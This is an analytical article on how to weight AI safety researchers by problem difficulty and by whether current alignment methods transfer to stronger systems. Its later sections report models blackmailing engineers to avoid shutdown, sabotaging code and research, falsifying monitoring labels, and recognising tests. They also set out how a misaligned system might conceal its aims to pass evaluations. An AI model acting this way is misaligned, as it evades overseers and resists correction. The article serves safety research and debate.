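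A further comment was that any weighted sum of people works reasonably well only when the kinds of safety work being added can replace each other. Debate and amplification can, since both are ways of using AI systems to help people supervise AI. Other kinds of work are complements, as when a system has to be both aligned and robust. The total can then look healthy while nobody works on something essential.

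### Anthropic's three scenarios

Leech's model has one parameter for transfer, whereas Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views describes three scenarios in which the value of each kind of research differs. Anthropic divides its safety research into "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and includes RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate. Alignment science, which includes interpretability and red-teaming, tests whether those methods work and whether they will also work on more capable systems.

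| Scenario | State of the problem | Role of alignment capabilities | Role of alignment science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient | Trains beneficial systems | Shows that the systems are safe |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | May be how developers avoid catastrophe | Finds the weaknesses in training methods |
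| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Its failure is evidence that the problem is unsolvable | Supplies the case for halting development |

The intermediate scenario covers a range of difficulty. At the easier end, Anthropic expects further work on methods like Constitutional AI to achieve a lot, while at the harder end interpretability looks most promising. Two people who call themselves moderate can therefore disagree about whether preference tuning or interpretability deserves more weight.

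Alignment science keeps a substantial role in all three scenarios, although most of it is work on current models. The 550/50 example, which gives all prosaic work a weight of 0.05 in the hard world, is therefore too crude to represent Anthropic's view. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can align a superintelligence, but an interpretability researcher might still help prevent a catastrophe by showing governments that a system is dangerous. That researcher would have a high weight in a count of people preventing catastrophe but no weight in a count of people solving alignment.

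Anthropic suggests that alignment capabilities may be its most impactful research in the optimistic scenario, where safety proves tractable. It also writes that much less would depend on its work in that case, since catastrophic failures would be unlikely whatever it did. A weight of 1 in an easy world therefore means that people are doing the right kind of work, even if each of them removes little risk. Estimating how much risk they remove requires a marginal value calculation.

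### Martin's ten levels

Sammy Martin's scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* is more detailed. At each level he names a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI. The last column uses the same categories of work as the earlier headcounts.

| Level | What is sufficient | Kind of work that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system clearly bad goals | None in particular |
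| 2 | RLHF, applied carefully across many situations | Preference tuning |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Preference tuning |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Research on supervision |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants | Research on supervision, partly by AI |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Evaluations and deliberate provocation |
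| 8 | Theory that explains in advance how models will generalise | Foundational work |
| 9 | A new paradigm to replace deep learning | Foundational work |
| 10 | Nothing | None |

The scale has two breaks. Above level 3, Martin assumes that a model aware of its situation, and good enough to earn perfect human feedback, has probably learned to give people what they want to see, so human approval no longer shows that the model is aligned. Above level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a sudden jump in capability after which earlier methods stop working. A belief about difficulty affects a headcount most at these breaks, because an entire kind of work is no longer enough on its own.

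A technique that is insufficient on its own can still be useful. Martin describes the techniques as cumulative, and expects scalable oversight, for instance, to rely on component systems that developers have already tuned with RLHF. Someone who believes the difficulty is at level 6 should therefore give preference tuning some weight as a component of other techniques. How much weight can't be calculated from the level numbers, because the scale is, as Martin says, ordinal. Level 8 is harder than level 4 but not twice as hard, and he suspects especially large jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. He also warns that the order of the levels may not match the difficulty of the research. Interpretability could turn out to be easier to achieve than scalable oversight, even though he considers oversight with interpretability more powerful.

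Martin uses the scale to explain why pessimists often dismiss optimists' work as capabilities research. A technique that falls short of the true level of difficulty still makes a system look aligned, and often makes it more useful and easier to sell. Someone who believes the problem is at level 6 sees improving Constitutional AI as product development, and someone who believes it is at level 8 may see interpretability research the same way. In 2023, Martin placed the methods developers were applying to leading models between levels 2 and 3, and reported substantial research on levels 4 to 6. A person who placed the problem at level 8 would therefore have counted very few alignment researchers.

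#### From probabilities to weights

The 2024 follow-up *How difficult is AI Alignment?* replaces the single difficulty level with probability distributions and works out what four of them imply for research such as RLHF.

- If most of the probability is on the easy levels, with a small chance of extreme difficulty, it makes sense to improve existing methods and then move up the scale. The follow-up associates this view with many AI companies.
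- A flatter distribution favours research on the middle levels. RLHF, which already receives heavy investment, becomes a poor use of additional effort, though it is unclear whether improving it does harm.
- If most of the probability is on the hardest levels, even work on the middle levels is probably not worthwhile unless it prepares for something harder, and RLHF may do net harm.
- Some researchers have a distribution with two peaks, one easy and one hard. They can consider RLHF neutral or positive and also want more theory.

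The simplest way to turn a distribution into a weight is to add up the probabilities of all the levels at which a technique would be sufficient. Suppose someone puts 40% on levels 1 to 3, 40% on levels 4 to 7 and 20% on levels 8 to 10. Constitutional AI would get a weight of 0.4, and the experiments at level 7 a weight of 0.8. This rule undervalues Constitutional AI if more advanced methods build on it, and it overvalues the experiments by counting the easy worlds, where nobody needs them. Correcting either error requires judgements about how techniques depend on one another, which the probabilities do not include.

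Stephen McAleese, who compiled the 2025 headcount, suggested measuring difficulty on two axes instead of one: how demanding a task an aligned AI must perform to reduce the overall risk, and how complex the feedback must be to keep it aligned while it does so. The follow-up rejects the idea because beliefs about the two usually go together. People who think that AI must do something as difficult as building self-replicating nanotechnology also tend to think that only very complex feedback would be safe, while those who think that automated cybersecurity might suffice tend to expect simpler feedback to work. But this is a correlation between opinions, and someone who holds one belief without the other would need different weights.

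A change in where someone thinks the difficulty comes from can change a weight, even if they think alignment is about as hard as before. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger reports that in early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%. He remained most concerned about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which might select for systems that seek power. Someone who adopted his views would still consider alignment hard, but should give less weight to research on misalignment from pre-training and keep a high weight for experiments on training with long tasks.

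### Large efforts and missing ideas

Martin's levels combine the kind of work alignment needs with the amount. According to the follow-up, equal progress should take far more work at level 7 than at level 3. But the formula for Q(d) omits the amount of work remaining. Current prosaic work can therefore get full weight if the problem is at the Apollo mark on Olah's scale and almost none if it is at the P versus NP mark, even though a problem at the P versus NP mark may need far less labour.

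*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into alignment and safety, with a middle value of about 10,000. Like the paper's other figures, these come mostly from AI models, whose answers varied widely. If alignment is as large as Apollo, which took roughly 3.5 million person-years, the field has done less than 1% of the work. Rocketry had received a comparable amount of work by some point between 1945 and 1954. In 1945 German V-2 rockets were flying 200 miles and exploding. By 1949 Wernher von Braun's team in the United States had test-fired most of the captured V-2s and was starting to design an improved version. Few rocket engineers were trying to reach the Moon, but the Moon programme built on their work. An observer in 1950 could have given those engineers a weight close to 1, even though reaching the Moon would take hundreds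 of times as much work as they had done.

If alignment resembles P versus NP and needs 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, it may already have received enough labour. People who hold this view still don't think it is nearly solved, because they think very little of that labour went towards the missing idea. Suppose 10 people in a field of 600 are pursuing that idea and the other 590 have a weight of zero, so Q is 10. Tripling the 590 would leave Q at 10, whereas on the Apollo view it would add 1,180 to Q.

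Even rating alignment as only as hard as the steam engine can include a belief that current methods will transfer to more capable systems. One reader of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* took this level of difficulty to mean that present methods keep working all the way to superintelligence, perhaps because such a system is fairly easy to make accept correction and AI improves slowly enough for developers to test their methods on weaker models first. On this reading, a person who doubts that the methods carry over by definition rates alignment as harder, and prosaic work automatically gets a high weight if the problem is easy.

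The Apollo comparison also assumes that early methods carry over to later work. Early rocket engineers deserve a high weight because their methods carried over to larger rockets. Someone could expect alignment to take millions of person-years and also expect most current methods to fail, in which case the field would be both too small and working on the wrong things.

Even someone who denies that alignment is extraordinarily difficult, as Soares does, can apply a large discount. To illustrate the problem he considers neglected, Soares imagines a developer that trains its systems to pursue goals stated in English, accept being switched off and give good answers to moral dilemmas. The developer concludes that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities extend far beyond their training, but their alignment does not. In this example, the safety trainers were competent and their tests were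 accurate, but their weight in the formula is near zero.

On Soares's view, researchers' weight depends on what they chose to work on, and could rise if they changed subject. He wrote partly because he hoped new researchers would take up the central problems. On the P versus NP view, changing subject would help less, because few people are qualified to find the missing idea. Both views can produce the same low headcount, but Soares's view is a reason to redirect existing researchers, while the P versus NP view is a reason to search for rare talent or gain time by slowing AI development.

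### Discounts that do not depend on transfer

Some people accept that prosaic work will carry over but still give it a low weight. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much contributions to it would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was or would become, and called all the scores entirely subjective.

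| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning is research on representing what people want in a form that can guide an AI system, and includes the methods behind RLHF. Critch agrees that it helps with alignment, which he defines as getting a system to do what a person or institution wants. He gives it 1 out of 10 because he expects companies to use it mainly to model consumers and improve products and advertisements. He also worries more about what happens when many institutions deploy many AI systems, each doing what its owner wants. Interpretability scores 8, largely because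 it could help institutions understand and trust one another's systems and show governments that their demands are technically feasible. Agent foundations, which pessimists about transfer often put first, scores only 3. Evidence that current methods work on superintelligence would do little to change these scores.

#### Work that firms would do anyway

Critch's forecast that preference learning will not be neglected at all by 2030 rests on commercial incentives. Advertisers have always needed to know what people want, and technology companies cannot sell unreliable products, so they will pay for preference learning and robustness without encouragement from anyone worried about extinction. Leech cites a similar argument from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. A cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a sofa cushion to reach the dust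 inside, so nobody would buy it until someone had found a way to give it the right goals.

A later commenter on Leech's model described this happening in practice. The commenter was helping deploy AI in hospital radiology departments, where the team had to build extra models to detect unusual cases and check that each image showed the right part of the body. From this and similar pressures elsewhere, the commenter concluded that much of the work at Anthropic and Redwood was far from neglected, and that agent foundations and the detailed study of how models work internally deserved more of the funding.

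This argument is about what one more person would add. If a company would have employed 200 people on RLHF anyway, their work still helps as much as it would if a charity paid for it. A description of the field should therefore give them their full weight, even though a donor who pays for a 201st may achieve little. Critch scores helpfulness and neglect in separate columns. Combining them in a single weight makes the field look smaller when companies invest in it.

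Critics also disputed the premise. One reader thought the core disagreement was whether existing incentives to work on preference learning and robustness are strong enough that people mostly don't need to worry about those areas. The reader doubted that they are. Incentives may also weaken when they matter most, because a company has a strong reason to fix faults that customers notice and less reason to fix those that neither its customers nor its staff can detect.

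#### Work that speeds up AI

Critch also objects that progress in preference learning, and in alignment research generally, leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties governing their use. This effect can make a weight negative. In the hard world of the 550/50 example, changing the prosaic weight from 0.05 to −0.05 reduces the total from 77.5 to 22.5. At −0.1 the total would be −5, meaning the field as a whole would be making matters worse.

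A reply to Critch pointed out that he had omitted the main benefit Christiano expects. If alignment becomes cheaper and easier, more of the systems companies deploy will be aligned, and misaligned systems will have a smaller competitive advantage. Anthropic adds that developers may invest more in safety when they see that alignment research makes their products more valuable. Whether preference tuning has a positive or negative weight on these grounds depends on how much it speeds up deployment compared with how much it improves the deployed systems.

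Difficulty matters here too, because accelerating a technique does the most damage when the technique is not good enough. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, if lower-level methods are insufficient and developers will perfect them anyway, extra work on them could mainly hide alignment failures. The paper makes exceptions for techniques that developers would not produce by default and for those that researchers must master before working on harder ones. A pessimist might therefore give RLHF a negative weight but an unprofitable level 4 supervision method a positive one, even while expecting both to fail on a superintelligence.

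## Arguments that work on present systems will not carry over

Anyone who gives prosaic alignment work a low weight needs a reason to expect that methods that succeed now will fail on much more capable systems. Critics of this work mainly give four reasons: capabilities may suddenly jump ahead of alignment, people may be unable to check what a smarter system does, a misaligned system may behave well under test, and the first serious failure may leave nobody able to correct it. A person can accept any one of these without the others, and which ones they accept affects which work they discount and by how much.

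### The sharp left turn

Soares builds his argument on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, which usually served that end. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start pursuing it. They invented condoms. Soares expects something similar to happen to AI systems, for these reasons:

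1. At some point an AI system will become highly capable far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without explicit training for its most skilled feats.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so different systems tend to acquire the same general abilities.
3. Nothing as strong pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted.
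4. A capable system has reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, and this works against any habit of accepting shutdown that it learned in training.

Soares concludes that the methods that kept a system aligned before its jump to general intelligence will by default stop working when the jump happens. He means the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. The system does not have to rewrite its own code to make this jump, since humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

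If the jump happens, the sharp left turn argument justifies a weight near zero for techniques that train good behaviour into current models. If a technique would otherwise deserve a weight of w and someone gives the jump a probability of q, they should give the technique an expected weight of (1 − q) × w. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disagreed with parts of Soares's case, put roughly 20% on Soares's view. At that probability, a weight of 0.8 falls only to 0.64. Reducing it to 0.05 would take a probability of about 94%, so the argument supports a very large discount only for people who are nearly sure the jump will happen.

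Critics have attacked the analogy most effectively by questioning which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI training. Evolution selected genes, which build a brain that then learns its values over a lifetime. One reader therefore thought that how people learn values from experience was a better guide to AI training than how evolution shaped people. Another pointed out that human behaviour has carried over rather well, since people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their ancestors did. AI developers also choose what their systems learn from, which evolution could not do. These objections don't refute Soares, since genetic fitness was still lost as a goal, but they weaken the claim that such a loss is predictable.

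How sharp the drop is depends only on the first premise. If abilities spread gradually into new fields, alignment could still fail to keep up, but in small steps that developers might notice. Some of Soares's critics expect gradual progress because a large organisation would probably have a slightly weaker system before anyone had one that could threaten the world. Soares answers with one example, that humans abruptly broke the animal kingdom's records for speed, altitude and carrying capacity, and he chose not to pursue the disagreement further.

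A language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not change his mind, because he expects weak systems to do well on such measures. A technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him, and so might systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he could not say in advance which thresholds. He admitted that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late.

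### Soares's review of research plans

Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, applied this argument to the research of 2022. He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help keep a highly capable system directed at a chosen goal.

| Plan | Proposal | Soares's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory supported by MIRI | Clear up confusions about minds and goals | Attacks part of the problem |
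| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | Find concepts that any mind would form, and use them to read an AGI's thoughts | Would solve a large part if its main hypothesis held, which he doubts |
| Interpretability | Understand a model's internal computations | Small benefit at present; could matter more if far more ambitious |
| Concept extrapolation (Stuart Armstrong) | Make a system extend its goals sensibly as its picture of the world changes | Small benefit at present |
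| Truthful AI (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Train systems to tell the truth, then ask them about deception | Assumes a solution to the problem |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ARC) | Train a second system to report what the first one knows | Assumes that most abilities come from gradual training |
| AI services (Eric Drexler) | Divide work among narrow systems | Tries to avoid the problem |
| Better training (Hubinger, Ngo and others) | Find training that produces capable and aligned systems | Assumes the problem away |
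| Political agreement (Critch) | Get companies and governments to cooperate on safety | Worth attempting, but not a technical solution |

In a footnote, Soares counted about three approaches that attack part of the problem, one or two that might help if they succeeded wildly, about two that offer small benefits, and nine or more that assume the problem away or try to avoid it. If we weight these groups 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and count one approach in the second group and nine in the fourth, the total is 3.7 out of 15, or about a quarter. Soares was slightly pleased by how many approaches seemed relevant to him.

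Soares thought that a large majority of the field, measured in hours worked, was not trying to solve the problem he expected to be fatal. He put the number of people doing the kind of theory he favoured at three to six, and thought nobody was spending much time on natural abstractions. He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred fairly independent lines of research as promising as natural abstractions. McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical researchers in 2022, so on Soares's view the field already had enough people, but most of them were working on other things.

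These judgements can't be used directly as weights in a quality-adjusted headcount, because Soares credited research for choosing the right target even when he expected it to fail. A weight should also reflect the work's chance of success. That would lower the weight of the theory he favoured too, since he thought it might take a century at its recent pace.

The list may also be biased. Soares noted that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost every researcher whose work he considered relevant and new. MIRI may be good at finding such people, but its staff could also overlook the same work when they award funding and when they judge the field. One reader complained that the list omitted their theoretical work. The reader had designed an agent and proved that, with one parameter set high enough, it would not try to kill everyone. The design was impractical to run and relied on a strong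 assumption, but it was an attempt at the kind of guarantee that foundational researchers want.

#### Replies from the researchers

Soares wrote most of the review as imaginary conversations and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. Several of the researchers corrected him.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that Truthful AI was not an attempt at the hard part of alignment. He hoped that norms of truthfulness would help society deal with hard problems, and that the project would attract talented people to questions that partly overlap with alignment. He did not see the hard part clearly himself. He feared that working on it too early would lead to research he later thought missed the point, so he preferred to build up knowledge around it and return to it from time to time. He still thought the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. His reply supports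 giving his own work a modest weight, since he claims an indirect benefit and under Soares's test only direct benefits count.

A researcher who works on eliciting latent knowledge objected that this work was meant as one part of a solution. It addresses how people can oversee a system that knows more than they do, whereas the sharp left turn concerns what a system's goals become in new situations. A complete solution may need to address both problems, so it would be a mistake to give work on one a weight of zero because it doesn't solve the other.

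Armstrong and Soares largely agreed about the problem, including that goals have to keep their meaning when a system's understanding changes, but they valued the same research differently. Armstrong had concluded, after years of work, that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. He had started with image classifiers that must detect when two explanations fit their training data equally well. Soares couldn't see how this would help direct an AGI.

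Wentworth said he spent most of his time on how minds and machines represent abstractions, including trying to prove that his conclusions extend to new kinds of systems. Soares, who counted almost nobody in this category, had therefore missed at least one person.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted that the plans he considered do little about a sharp left turn. He thought one was unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios he did expect. Christiano had not seen the sharp left turn emerge as a common obstacle when ARC looked for ways particular proposals could fail. Neither man claims that current techniques would survive one. Shah, at least, disagrees with Soares about q, the probability that it happens.

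#### What the jump would do to scientific findings

A reader asked why research on current models should be any less useful than research on animal brains, which neuroscientists use to learn about human ones. Another reader, interpreting Soares's position, thought he would see some use in a perfect understanding of how GPT-3 or AlphaZero reasons. In their account, current research is nowhere near that, and people would have little time to study the AI equivalent of a human before someone caused a disaster with it.

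On this account, findings lose value gradually. Suppose knowledge of current models cuts the time needed to understand a more dangerous one from ten years to two. If developers have three years, the knowledge is extremely valuable, but if they have six months, it may achieve nothing. The value of a training technique doesn't depend on time in this way, because the technique either keeps the system aligned through the jump or doesn't.

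### Oversight of systems smarter than people

Aschenbrenner's low count in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* relied on a different argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He argued that current methods rely on human judgement, which will become unreliable once systems are superhuman. Success at correcting weaker systems is therefore poor evidence that the same methods will work on stronger ones.

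Hubinger accepts this argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though he thought in late 2025 that developers had not yet encountered the difficulty. AI assistance mainly saved time, even when the records of a model's actions were long enough for it to be useful.

The argument implies that the weight of ordinary RLHF should decline gradually, since people will lose the ability to check some kinds of work before others. One could set that weight equal to the share of a system's decisions that people can still judge, but this would probably be too generous, because the most dangerous decisions may be among the hardest to check. The discount applies only to techniques that depend on unaided human judgement. The same argument is a reason to increase the weight of scalable oversight.

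The strongest reply is that an overseer able to see inside a system doesn't have to be as capable as the system. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it, so he sees no fundamental reason for oversight through interpretability to become harder as models improve. If he is right, researchers could keep finding and fixing faults after people can no longer judge behaviour directly.

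Soares does see a reason why interpretability tools might stop working. He imagines someone who scans animal brains throughout evolution, learns to decode the visual cortex, and then finds the same tools inadequate for a human thinking about topology. For interpretability to solve the hard problem, he thinks, the tools must keep working on difficult concepts after the jump, the system's design must allow people to direct it at a chosen goal, and the tools must give people enough understanding to do so. He doubts all three. He still supports more interpretability work, mostly because it would make another plan more effective. Both men would hire the same interpretability researcher, but Hubinger has reason to give that researcher much more weight in the count.

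### Good behaviour under test

Interpretability matters more if behaviour can't be trusted even when people are able to judge it. A misaligned system that recognises a test has reason to pass it, so that developers will deploy it unchanged. If it is capable enough to do this consistently, developers can't use good results to tell it apart from an aligned system. Training against every failure they detect may also leave them with a model that has only the failures they can't detect.

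Hubinger describes two ways current training might produce such a system. In early 2024 he gave the first a 10–15% chance of being catastrophic and the second a 20–25% chance.

The first begins with personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate from its training text. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so further training favours other characters. Once a model is strong enough to do this well, training may favour the superintelligent character. If that character is misaligned, it may hide its aims much better than fictional AI villains do. Hubinger thinks the worst behaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from something like those villains. As of late 2025, models that tried to hide their misalignment were still bad at it, but there were signs that they were getting better at recognising tests.

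The second is his main concern, reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. Its steps are:

1. Developers have a commercial reason to train AI on such tasks, which reward gaining resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training produces a system that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most such systems would want to appear aligned, so that they still have the same goals when developers deploy them.
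4. Once a system appears aligned, training that rewards only results no longer corrects its goals.

When Hubinger wrote the essay, he thought developers had done too little training of this kind to encounter the problem. On his view, models' good behaviour at the time was therefore weak evidence about this danger.

The argument implies a sharp drop for behavioural tests, because a system that can reliably recognise tests and conceal its aims will pass all of them. The drop might still come at different times for different tests. Researchers writing on Anthropic's blog have built a benchmark from records that exploit blind spots in AI monitoring systems. But at least some misbehaviour was still visible in mid-2026. Anthropic has published four case studies from that time in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI,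 and coached whistleblowers.

Work on model organisms keeps a high weight, because researchers already know what is wrong with the model and can check whether a method finds or removes it. Hubinger wants to use model organisms to study the problems of long tasks before developers meet them in practice. He also wants researchers to learn to predict which training will lead to misalignment, so they can trust a training run whose results they cannot fully evaluate. However, a planted fault may be easier to find or remove than one that arose by itself.

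The best case against Hubinger's second step came from a commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, who argued that models start out with benign tendencies and that reinforcement learning would have to select very strongly against these to produce a dangerous agent, probably more strongly than developers ever will. The commenter also thought current systems already provide evidence about the hard part of the problem, since they show that intelligence does not always look like ruthless optimisation. Hubinger would presumably answer that those systems have had little training on long tasks. The disagreement is about how much of that training it takes to change a model's goals, and experiments could help settle it.

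### No second attempt

*AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, also argues that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". People may be unable to learn from such a failure, so alignment methods must work on the first system capable of disempowering humanity, even though developers will have been able to test them only on safer ones.

Having only one attempt raises the standard a method has to meet, but doesn't by itself show that the method will fail. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working on each independent attempt. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83%, so losing four of them cuts the method's value by nearly two thirds. A method with a 90% chance of working loses only about a tenth of its value. The argument therefore favours methods that people have good reason to trust beforehand, and its effect on weights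 is gradual.

The argument that developers get only one attempt at a dangerous system justifies a large discount only when combined with one of the other arguments. If dangerous systems behaved like safe ones, developers could practise on the safe ones for as long as they liked, and one attempt would be enough. Yudkowsky adds that developers may have little time with intermediate systems. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day.

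For Soares, a method that must work the first time does not need a mathematical proof, which only foundational work could provide. He calls it silly to seek provable guarantees, and would describe an AGI as safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Some engineering could meet that standard.

Ngo gives foundational work and interpretability extra credit for a related reason. If such principled research succeeds, people are more likely to know in advance that it will work. He is unsure whether RLHF and most evaluations help or harm, although he puts the overall chance of catastrophe below 50%. Someone can therefore discount prosaic work heavily because its benefits are unreliable, without expecting catastrophe. Shah replied that most progress comes from engineering without that assurance, and that such work could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could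 be certain beforehand.

Findings should lose less value than techniques here, and may even gain some, because the fewer chances developers have to correct a mistake, the more they need to predict how a system will behave. The main reply to Yudkowsky is that many failures come before the fatal one. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) treats a tendency towards blackmail as a fault to diagnose and repair, and says that models were not yet capable enough for it to pose a catastrophic risk.

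### Experiments on whether alignment training generalises

Researchers cannot test an alignment method on a superintelligence, but they can test whether it still works after smaller changes in AI systems. The most studied of these changes is the one from chatbots to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with less supervision.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports an earlier finding that standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Developers who rely on such training assume that good behaviour will carry over to new situations and to new scaffolds, the software that lets a language model take actions. According to the paper, it is unclear how much alignment is generally lost when a language model becomes an agent.

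Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found the same gap in the company's models. They placed Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 sometimes did these things. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. Such training had been enough for models used largely for conversation.

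They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across the three kinds of situation.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of the model declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples, 85 million tokens of text | About 1% |
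| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About the same as the larger set |

The first result supports the pessimists, because the model still misbehaved two thirds as often as before after seeing thousands of examples of correct behaviour in situations very like the test. The last result supports the optimists. The training contained only conversations in which a user faced the dilemma, yet the model behaved better when it faced one itself, and it did better on a broader assessment than models trained on situations resembling the test. This improvement depended on the quality of the advice, and without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

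Training on the test situations also made the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. A good score can therefore mislead developers even if the model isn't trying to deceive them.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test Hubinger's concern about long tasks that reward gaining power. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no systematic evidence on how their methods would work as models became more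 capable. They also did not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models that read documents describing different principles, and then received identical alignment training, could end up with different values. This supports a premise of the concealment argument, since good behaviour on the same examples did not determine the values behind it. The method also gives developers a way to influence those values, and it substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents.

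Results from OpenAI are similarly mixed. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reported that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted when others tried to undermine them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether training a model on documents about AI behaviour changes how it acts. A commentary on the results described benefits in chat and in some agentic tests close to the training documents, but no broad improvement on tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Documents about misaligned AI usually helped as much as documents about aligned AI, perhaps because both made the relevant concepts more prominent. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the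 models they tested, so outside replication would be valuable.

Even when training generalises, researchers have trouble predicting how. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's principles and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted to measure how training on one value changed a model's adherence to the others. Comparing written descriptions of the values hardly predicted these effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (where 1 is a perfect match in ordering). Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied the values did better, at 0.45, but left most of the variation unexplained. Getting alignment right on the first attempt would require much better predictions.

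The same study offers some evidence that findings can outlast particular models. The internal relationships between values were similar across two model families and across sizes from about 7 to 32 billion parameters, with an average correlation of 0.84. All of these models are far from superintelligent, so the result isn't evidence for or against a sharp left turn, but it suggests that a headcount should separate techniques from findings. Anthropic's chat-based safety training was no longer enough once its models became agents, while the research into why it failed helped improve later models. Someone who expects this pattern to continue might give little weight to writing the original training examples and much more to working out why they failed, even if the same employees did both.

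## The case that preference tuning and reliability work are the central work

Preference tuning and reliability work deserve a high weight if the methods that make current models behave well are early versions of the methods that will align much more capable ones. Optimists expect this because language models absorb human concepts and norms from text, developers can correct mistakes from one model to the next, safety in most industries comes from layers of ordinary precautions, and later methods already build on RLHF. Several of these optimists still consider alignment unsolved.

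### Human values in the training text

Early alignment researchers mostly had in mind systems that learn by trial and error, as game-playing programs do. To align such a system, developers would have had to turn everything people value into a score for it to maximise. Roger Dearnaley estimates in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* that even a passable description of human values would take about a gigabyte, which nobody could write by hand. A language model learns most of this information from text. Dearnaley claims that since about GPT-4, models have answered questions about human values better than humans do. Developers who still need a score can have a language model judge outputs, as in Constitutional AI.

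Dearnaley thinks language models have also removed an older worry, that an AI system might develop concepts too alien for people to instruct it. Researchers used to ask how anyone could tell a machine to maximise the diamond in a box if it had no concept of a diamond or a box. A user can now give a language model that instruction, and it will check whether industrial-grade diamond is acceptable. In a related argument in 2023, Anthropic said it expected larger models to understand human values more accurately and learn them more easily.

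A system can understand human values without caring about them, and Dearnaley agrees that the danger of extinction comes from systems that don't care. His argument still makes preference tuning look more powerful, because training only has to favour some of the many characters a model can already play, rather than teach values from nothing. The same flexibility lets users talk a model into playing a different character, and he thinks developers will never be able to prevent this completely.

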